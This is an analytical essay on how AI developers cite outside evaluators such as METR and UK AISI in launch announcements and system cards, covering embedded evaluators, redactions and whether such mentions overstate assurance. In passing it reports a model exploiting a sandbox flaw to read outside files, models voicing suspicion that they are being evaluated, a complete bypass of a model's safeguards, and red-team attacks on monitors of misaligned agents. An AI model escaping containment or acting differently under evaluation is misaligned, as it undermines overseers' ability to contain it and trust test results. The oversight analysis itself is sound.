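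Independent confirmation of the threshold would have been especially useful because the public cannot check it. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had redacted many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. METR reviewed the part of that report on automated research, but METR's *Updates* page dates the review to November 5, more than six weeks after Opus 5.5 came out.

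Anthropic ran the alignment audit itself, but a reader could also easily think METR was involved, because the announcement says that METR tested the model and then that the model did better than any before it on an alignment test. METR's review of the company's argument about misalignment came on October 20, four weeks after the launch. Frontier Design may have examined the model's behaviour, but Anthropic did not specify in that passage what either evaluator had looked at.

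Anthropic's defence is that it hid nothing, because it printed METR's text in the card, caveats included, and an executive summary has to leave things out. But the caveat about thresholds is short and bears directly on the sentence Anthropic wrote. "METR tested the model's research abilities for two weeks but did not check our threshold" would have been only slightly longer.

### Who wrote METR's summary?

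METR drafted the three summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR signed off on the final versions. METR disclosed this at the top of each summary and said that it had worked under an unpaid agreement.

Under this arrangement, METR vouches for every sentence that appears, but some of what it first wrote may have been cut. For example, a draft might say, "The model is unlikely to automate research fully, but we could not rule out a large acceleration." If the company deleted the second half, METR could still honestly vouch for the first, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

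Such changes are hard to trace from the printed texts. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the only sign of a change is that the model's name appears in square brackets throughout METR's text, presumably because someone replaced a code name METR had used. Comparing the card with METR's website does not help, because both carry the agreed version.

METR had published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had summarised it separately in the system card. The summary was less faithful than a reprint would have been, but readers could see this by comparing the two documents. Anthropic's method shows the tester's caveats to anyone who reads that far into the card, but it makes the company's influence on the wording harder to see.

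Anthropic appears to have edited METR's text on Mythos 5.1 lightly. In it, METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model helped them, and suggests that Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like the speedrun. A company determined to polish the text would probably have cut both comments. However, both imply that the models are less capable than they look, which supports Anthropic's claim that the risk is low, so Anthropic had some reason to keep them. The text also includes METR's finding of an above-trend result on one research task, which is stronger evidence of light editing.

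When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, it published its assessments of both versions of the report, with an appendix on the differences. METR could similarly publish the first draft of its own summary beside the final one, with confidential facts blacked out, which would let readers see the edits.

### Claude Mythos 5.1: Mostly Anthropic's own evidence

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on two kinds of evidence. One was background knowledge about trends and earlier models. The other came from Anthropic:

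- scores on 212 benchmarks
- answers to a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the controls on it
- an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research and development at Anthropic

METR ran its own tests as a supplement. It again had 10 business days of API access, this time with the model's reasoning visible, and it used three tasks: the speedrun, LMCA, and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

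In a footnote, METR disclosed that one more source, which it could not identify "at this time," had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The public cannot judge how good this source was, though it is an important part of the assessment because METR had failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 by testing alone in June.

Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on METR's tasks. It did much better on the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it remained below expert level on LMCA and Sunlight, which required the most judgement.

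METR thought the contrast reflected how much feedback the model gets. In a speedrun, an agent changes the training code, runs it, checks whether the time improved and tries again. Much real research gives sparser and more expensive feedback. A team deciding how to train its next large model may get only one attempt, so it needs foresight and what researchers call taste. METR tentatively concluded that the model's strengths were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it.

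The table sets Anthropic's claims in the executive summary beside METR's text, as Anthropic printed it in the same card.

| Anthropic's summary | METR's text |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 is "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" | It is still below expert level at the skills associated with researchers' judgement |
| Its ability to accelerate research is "in line with current trends" | Its speedrun result fits "an above-trend increase" in some abilities that matter for AI research |
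| METR's findings were "consistent with this assessment" | METR did not mean to verify compliance with any specific threshold |

The second row is the most troubling. Anthropic wrote that the model was on trend and cited METR in support, but METR had reported a sign that some relevant abilities were above trend. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the model's overall effect on research and METR was describing one task, of a kind it thought Anthropic's training might have favoured. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's word "consistent" would not know that METR had found anything pointing the other way.

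Anthropic measures "current trends" with an index that combines many benchmark results, on which Mythos 5.1 scored about 162 and Mythos 5 about 159.5. Recent models, including Mythos 5.1, sit above the line that fits the models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. That may be right, but the 95% intervals for Mythos 5.1 (158 to 169) and Mythos 5 (156 to 165) overlap heavily, so a modest further acceleration would be hard to detect.

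METR also expected Mythos 5.1 to make researchers noticeably faster, and probably help them more than Mythos Preview had. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview in April, they reported, on average, a roughly fourfold gain in productivity over working without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspected that the staff's figure was too high, but it did not assess Anthropic's method or make its own estimate for Mythos 5.1.

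A fourfold gain for individuals and a less than twofold gain overall are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes people four times faster at a share s of the work and changes nothing else, total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/4)

The result is 1.8 if s is 60% and 2.1 if s is 70%. These shares are invented, but they show that a small disagreement about how much of the work AI affects can determine whether a company falls above or below a twofold threshold. METR's finding that the model would noticeably accelerate researchers is consistent with both results, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

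Anthropic did not really rely on METR for its decision. At the end of the section on AI research, it wrote that its conclusion rested on its own staff's daily use of the model and on its measures of capability and research speed, neither of which includes METR's work. The decision therefore depends less on a two-week test, but METR is more prominent in the executive summary than in Anthropic's own reasoning.

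METR's tests added evidence of a kind that Anthropic had stopped collecting. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It instead used a newer internal test in which a model diagnoses real problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on that test.

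In other outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it in one sentence of the executive summary "for transparency," without naming the partner there. Readers can learn more from that sentence than from a statement that findings were consistent, because it describes something that happened.

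Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but wrote in the card that external evaluators' input "contributes to our risk determinations" and to its decisions about launching. When ARC tested GPT-4, by contrast, no one formally expected its findings to inform the release. Anthropic did not state in that passage what kind of outside result would delay a launch, so it is unclear how much influence the evaluators have.

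### Claude Mythos 5.2: Observations from almost seven weeks earlier

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. That day, METR (2026) published observations from September 23 about a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early."

METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a clear check can show whether an answer is right. It based this mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had shared in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

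METR phrased these conclusions as being about "Claude Mythos 5.2," although Anthropic had almost seven weeks to change the model after METR wrote them. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it wrote "the current model" about versions of GPT-4 that it never released. METR was more open, giving the date and the snapshot's name in the same paragraph. Someone who saw only the conclusion in bold would still think METR had tested the product on sale.

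Testing early also has an advantage, since observations made in September could in principle have affected what Anthropic did in October. METR had long complained that testers get access too late for their findings to prevent harm. The obvious remedy for the gap between the tested and final versions is to rerun a few important tasks on the final one. UK AISI did this in effect when it confirmed that its conclusions about a snapshot of Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the released model.

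Four days before the November launch, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which replaced its September text as its best account of the subject. The assessment drew on much more internal information, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR refers readers to the assessment for its broader view.

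Mowshowitz (2026) soon used the later work to argue against Anthropic's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the system card. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic on biological risk and tentatively on misalignment, but objected that the company should have judged its threshold for automated research crossed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

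The estimate of 1.9 is just below the twofold acceleration that Anthropic had used as a marker in its September cards, so it does not prove Mowshowitz right. But the range extends to 3, so Anthropic could have passed the marker. If Anthropic had cited only the September observations as "consistent" with staying below the marker, readers would not have known how hard it had become to tell.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), TechCrunch presented the launch as Anthropic's first since METR had found, with many uncertainties, that internal models were roughly doubling the company's rate of progress. A widely read news story had linked the release to the tester's own report, whereas in most earlier launches the public had learned of the tester's work through the company's description of it.

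TechCrunch also quoted Anthropic's admission that the new models, more often than any of its recent ones, voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic wrote that this "challenges our ability to assess how they will act in real-world settings." It had left the equivalent warning out of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcement a year earlier, so readers were now better able to judge reassuring behaviour tests, whether Anthropic or an outsider had run them.

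Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions no testers in its introduction except those who found that the models "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones. The contents of Mowshowitz's review show that the system card has separate sections on METR's report and UK AISI's testing. UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release, so its return to an Anthropic system card is consistent with October reports that American officials had lifted their restriction.

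### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. Astra's safety overview makes a claim about outside jailbreak testing but names no outside tester. The system card names Gray Swan, but only for work on a different weakness, so readers cannot use that work to check the claim.

Customers could learn more about how Astra behaves from UK AISI's evaluation in late September than from the phrase "external testing", but the evaluation came too late for anyone deciding on launch day whether to let the model act on their behalf.

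Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers outside testing under separate headings for each risk, which helps readers see what each test concerned. Anthropic's announcement for Opus 5.5 left this vague. The outside evaluators of xAI's Grok 4.20 had only an early snapshot, so their results may describe a somewhat different model from the one in the rest of its card.

METR's updates page, which runs to November 5, includes summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, but none for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any xAI model. This is weak evidence that METR did not test them, because the page also omits its September summary for Mythos 5.1. METR describes such evaluations as partly a way to pilot arrangements for outside testing, and a pilot does not oblige it to cover every company or announce which models it skipped.

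## October to December 2026: Evaluators inside the companies

While METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API for 10 business days, it also had staff working inside Anthropic with access to internal data. Anthropic calls this embedded evaluation. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they can study the company as well as its models.

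### What Anthropic committed to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in a September essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access, and promised that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. If companies promise each other to slow down, each needs a way to know that the others are doing so, and testing a finished model can't show that.

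On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave them company hardware, office space, and nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessment team. METR had done similar work on a smaller scale in March, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

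Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read the unpublished material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR will publish its risk assessments, and Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions. These terms are much better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions. But a right to publish conclusions does not extend to the evidence for them, as METR's November report showed.

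### Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic had announced a different kind of embedded evaluator four weeks earlier. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity.

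METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code is also at Accenture. Because Accenture uses Claude on that scale and sells advice on using AI, it has some interest in its clients trusting the product.

Anthropic admitted that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It would prefer pooled or government money, according to Stanciuc, but neither is available yet.

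An evaluator paid by the company it examines can still be useful. Businesses normally pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants work to published standards, need a licence, and can face penalties for a bad audit. Accenture's evaluators have no equivalent rules to cite if Anthropic dislikes a finding.

In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, a tiny share of the firm's revenue. Faculty is much smaller, so its managers could have more reason to worry about losing the contract.

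Anthropic also works with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic calls them all "evaluators", though their funding and independence differ a good deal.

### What METR found in eleven weeks

METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei's public commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment but used free credit for running Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

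METR called the access unprecedented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic provided, including:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- figures on the computing power used in each kind of training
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. For the first part it used Anthropic's index of benchmark results, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

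| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR had two possible explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

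All these figures describe the total change in pace from any cause, including hiring people or buying chips. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's twofold marker refers to the speed-up from AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it lifted the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the rise was to 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same share gives about 2.4 times. On this rough calculation, Anthropic was probably below the marker but could easily have been above it. The calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI would be larger.

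METR's staff don't seem to have expected this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How METR disclosed what was missing

At the top of the assessment, METR wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the removed information.

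METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other gaps where they occurred in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they concealed, but METR stated that its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

This partly fixes the problem METR had with GPT-4, when readers could learn very little from its silence. In November readers knew that the unseen evidence existed, roughly what it was about, and that METR had relied on it. According to Mowshowitz, for example, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see that they have to trust METR for that conclusion.

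They still can't tell whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other scientists might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra also thinks most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators are more useful when they produce new evidence. The November assessment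 produced new evidence, but the public received less than half of the best of it.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because data on what makes AI research faster could help competitors speed up, and Amodei's essay called for the opposite. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't separate the two motives.

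Mowshowitz thought the redactions were acceptable if the alternative was no report, but he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the evidence without competitors seeing it.

### Had the July models crossed a threshold?

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The Risk Report, from August, covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time."

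The two findings are compatible. A company sets an early warning threshold below the point of danger so that it has time to prepare. A model can cross that threshold without making a catastrophe likely, but the company should by then be taking whatever steps it had planned.

METR had read a private version of the Risk Report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

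METR calculated from numbers in the private version that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator. The public statement was literally true on that measure, because 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Mowshowitz reports that in November, after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

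METR had criticised the same part of Anthropic's previous Risk Report in May. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this." Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

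### Why a launch test could not have found this

A tester with API access can measure what a model does, but the threshold concerns how fast a company is progressing, which can't be measured by testing a single model. METR needed scores for a series of models over more than two years. To estimate how much of the change was due to AI, it also needed to know how much computing power and how many staff Anthropic had added. Bot Mutiny reports that METR reviewed data on both.

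Some of the relevant models had no launch, so pre-launch testing did not apply to them. On July 15, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally. Anthropic described this model as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models to the benchmark data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Anthropic's explanation of a one-time jump was easier to defend with only public models in the data.

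A launch tester also would not have seen the private Risk Report. Without it, METR could not have known that Anthropic itself considered a factor above two plausible.

The deeper work was slow, however. METR's review came 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report covers, and Anthropic had released several more models by then. An embedded team might get faster as it gets to know the company, but a long investigation will rarely fit into the weeks before a launch.

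### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered "No" in September, before METR's November reports. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The first charge is based on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation that METR grew out of, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects this was planned from the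 start but concedes there is no proof.

METR's published policy addresses part of this. METR turns down gifts from the leading companies' employees. It also commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies, as in the statement about social ties. But disclosing a friendship does not remove its influence. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would address the problem better than the policy does and probably wouldn't be expensive.

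Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens worth a lot of money. These matter less than cash would, since METR can't pay salaries with them. According to its funding update, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's tokens. It would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

Gyges cites a total of about 35 employees at METR and doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluating models. METR lists 27 technical staff, so the fraction may be larger than Gyges assumed, though many of them do other research. The November assessment suggests that a few people can answer one well-defined question about a company, but not that six could watch everything at a firm with thousands of employees or verify all the commitments Amodei mentioned.

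METR lacks a supervisor's authority over Anthropic and has not claimed to have it. In June it wrote that its work was not robust formal oversight. Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors fits badly because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's leverage is publicity. If Anthropic ended its access after a critical report, people would notice, and the company would lose some of the trust it had hoped to gain. How strongly that deters Anthropic depends on how much it values that trust.

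METR's conduct since September is some evidence against the view that it is too friendly to be useful. It published the finding about the threshold four days before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, and told readers how much Anthropic had cut. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both the May and November reviews that the risk was low. Neither side has yet faced the harder case where an embedded evaluator concludes that the risk is high and the company wants to go ahead anyway.

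### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot by talking to employees, and a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

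OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

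The accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes briefing an outside evaluator could share a document without permission, and a company could apply a vague secrecy rule more strictly to people it had come to find inconvenient. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised to choose between these explanations, and neither is clear from the public accounts.

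Even if OpenAI was right about its policies, the dismissals could affect outside evaluation. An employee who is unsure which facts they may share has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. An evaluator who hears nothing alarming then can't tell whether nothing is wrong or staff are holding back. Companies could reduce this problem by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

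On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was therefore still letting METR publish an unflattering result two weeks after the firings, although the testers may have done the work before the firings.

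### Outside auditors by December 31

The US government has also asked companies to bring in outsiders. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the date.

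Little is public about who the auditors will be or what they must do. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators," which is looser than a promise to hire an auditor. An evaluator could satisfy that wording without doing an audit, by running a few tests and advising the company privately. The public accounts do not define independence or specify whether an auditor may also be a large customer, as Accenture is of Anthropic, or whether it must publish anything.

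The word "hire" could also favour some candidates. METR, for example, could fill the role only if the government accepts an unpaid partnership. Consulting and accounting firms can accept payment and have far more staff, but most have much less experience testing advanced models.

The White House has set a deadline of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards on companies' internal controls. Companies are due to choose their auditors a month earlier, so an auditor who starts on time will have to begin with its own criteria or the company's.

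## Do these mentions imply more assurance than was given?

A mention implies too much if it leads ordinary readers to believe something the tester did not conclude. The argument that this happens rests on four claims: readers treat a respected name as a sign of approval, the caveats appear later or deep in a long document, companies choose whom to invite and what to quote, and testers who depend on access have a reason to soften their criticism.

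### What readers infer from a respected name

The closest experimental evidence is about medicines. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published an online randomized trial of 2,944 US adults (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Of the respondents, 39% believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011). Many also thought that approved drugs have no serious side effects. FDA approval is a demanding check, but these people believed it guaranteed much more than it does.

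Professionals can make a similar mistake. The FDA labels some treatments "breakthrough" to speed up their development. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* cites research in which the word led both physicians and patients to think a drug worked better than the evidence showed. *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* reports a US survey of pharmacists, most of them board-certified, who answered questions about approval standards correctly. But many did not know what the breakthrough label implied and may have overestimated the drugs that carried it.

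*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a related problem in financial auditing, called the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap has persisted even though auditors work to published standards.

These findings apply only partly to AI announcements. The FDA does approve drugs, and accountants do give an opinion on a company's books. UK AISI and METR do not approve AI models, so a reader would have to make a bigger mistake to think they had approved one. On the other hand, most Americans have heard of the FDA and few have heard of METR, so a reader may have only the company's sentence to judge by, or may ignore the unfamiliar name. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show how many people misread AI announcements.

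People have misread mentions of outside testing in AI, but nobody has counted how often. A trade publication wrongly reported that the government institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Anthropic's own safety standard. Even many people in AI safety credited METR with an oversight role it did not have. Some reporters got it right, including one at Digit who opened with UK AISI's caveat about Mythos Preview.

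The evidence about buyers is weaker. Small developers fear that customers will take a US government review of a model to mean approval, but a competitor's fear does not show that customers think this way.

### Where readers find the caveats

An accurate statement can mislead by leaving out its context. *FDA and the Media* describes an FDA press release about Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The FDA had approved the drug early, based on the first year's results from a two-year trial. The release said the manufacturer "has committed to continuing its trials," which was true, but the law required the company to do so. A reader could easily have mistaken a legal requirement for goodwill and missed how uncertain the evidence still was.

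Anthropic's mention of METR in its executive summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weakness. The mention is accurate, but METR's caveat about thresholds comes much later in the system card.

Many readers won't read an evaluation report in detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 10 experts on AI evaluation. Some of them said that policymakers, who have little time and often limited technical knowledge, tend to read such reports only at a high level. Busy customers probably do the same.

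METR often published its text on launch day in 2026, so the complaint that caveats come too late has become less fair. Caveats still come late for slower work, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and for tests that begin only after a launch.

### Who chooses the testers and the quotations?

Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They also found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that companies sometimes do not name evaluators they have used.

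This makes selective quotation possible, and there are signs of it. Anthropic left METR's above-trend result out of its summary for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI left UK AISI's complete bypass of GPT-5's safeguards out of its announcement. But both companies published these results in their system cards, which a company determined to hide bad results would not have done.

Companies' own rules also give readers little reason to assume that a bad result would have stopped the launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

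It is plausible but hard to prove that testers have reason to be mild. Financial auditing offers a rough way to judge their dependence. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. METR depends on AI companies for access, not fees. A tester that works equally with five developers gets 20% of its access from each, which would be over the limit if access were money. There are so few leading developers that a specialist tester can hardly avoid this.

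Testers' unflattering reports, such as those on GPT-5.6's safeguards and Anthropic's warning threshold, are some evidence against the claim. Dependence could still affect how findings are worded or what gets tested, and outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

### The case for the companies

The first defence is that most mentions are literally accurate. A reader who doubts an accurate mention can look up the tester's text and work out what was left out, while a false mention would invite a public correction from the tester. Accuracy is a good answer to a charge of lying, but an accurate mention can still give the wrong impression, as the FDA's press release did.

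The second defence is that system cards print the limits of the tests. Staufer and colleagues checked this in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside testers:

| What the report covered | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Testers' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Selection of testers, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
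| When the findings would stop applying | 0 |

Readers usually learned that a test had limits, but rarely how long it took or who controlled it. For example, the two governments' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got full marks for discussing limitations but none for disclosing how the institutes and companies had arranged the work.

Reports have improved since then. METR now discloses how many days it had for testing and how much control the company had over its text, and Anthropic reprints these disclosures. The second defence therefore works for the body of a recent Anthropic system card, but it does not help someone who reads only the announcement.

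The third defence is that criticising companies for these mentions would discourage testing and disclosure. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a company criticised for every mention could stop naming its testers or stop inviting them. The companies that publish most are also the easiest to criticise. Readers can compare Anthropic's sentences with METR's text because Anthropic printed both, but they can't make that comparison for a company that names no testers.

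Losing outside results would do real damage. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these results did not come from pre-launch safety tests, but they suggest that a second measurement often gives a noticeably different score.

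Although this is a strong reason not to attack companies simply for mentioning a test, it does little to justify vague mentions, which are unfair to the more open companies. One developer might give a tester two months and internal records, while another gives three days and API access. If both write that outside testing was "consistent" with their conclusions, the first gets no credit for the extra access. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about safety claims in general: careful developers bear higher costs than less careful ones, who can make much the same claims.

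Many announcements and executive summaries therefore do imply more assurance than was given, but this is much less true of the detailed sections of the better system cards. The missing information often already exists, and the company could move a little of it closer to the claim.

### What audit cards and STREAM would add

Several groups have proposed standard ways to report AI tests. They designed these for full reports, so a company would have to pick out the parts that fit in a short mention.

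Audit cards, the proposal by Staufer and colleagues, cover the circumstances of a test as well as its method. Drawing on 25 earlier papers, they recommend that a report cover:

- who the testers are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, and for what purpose
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
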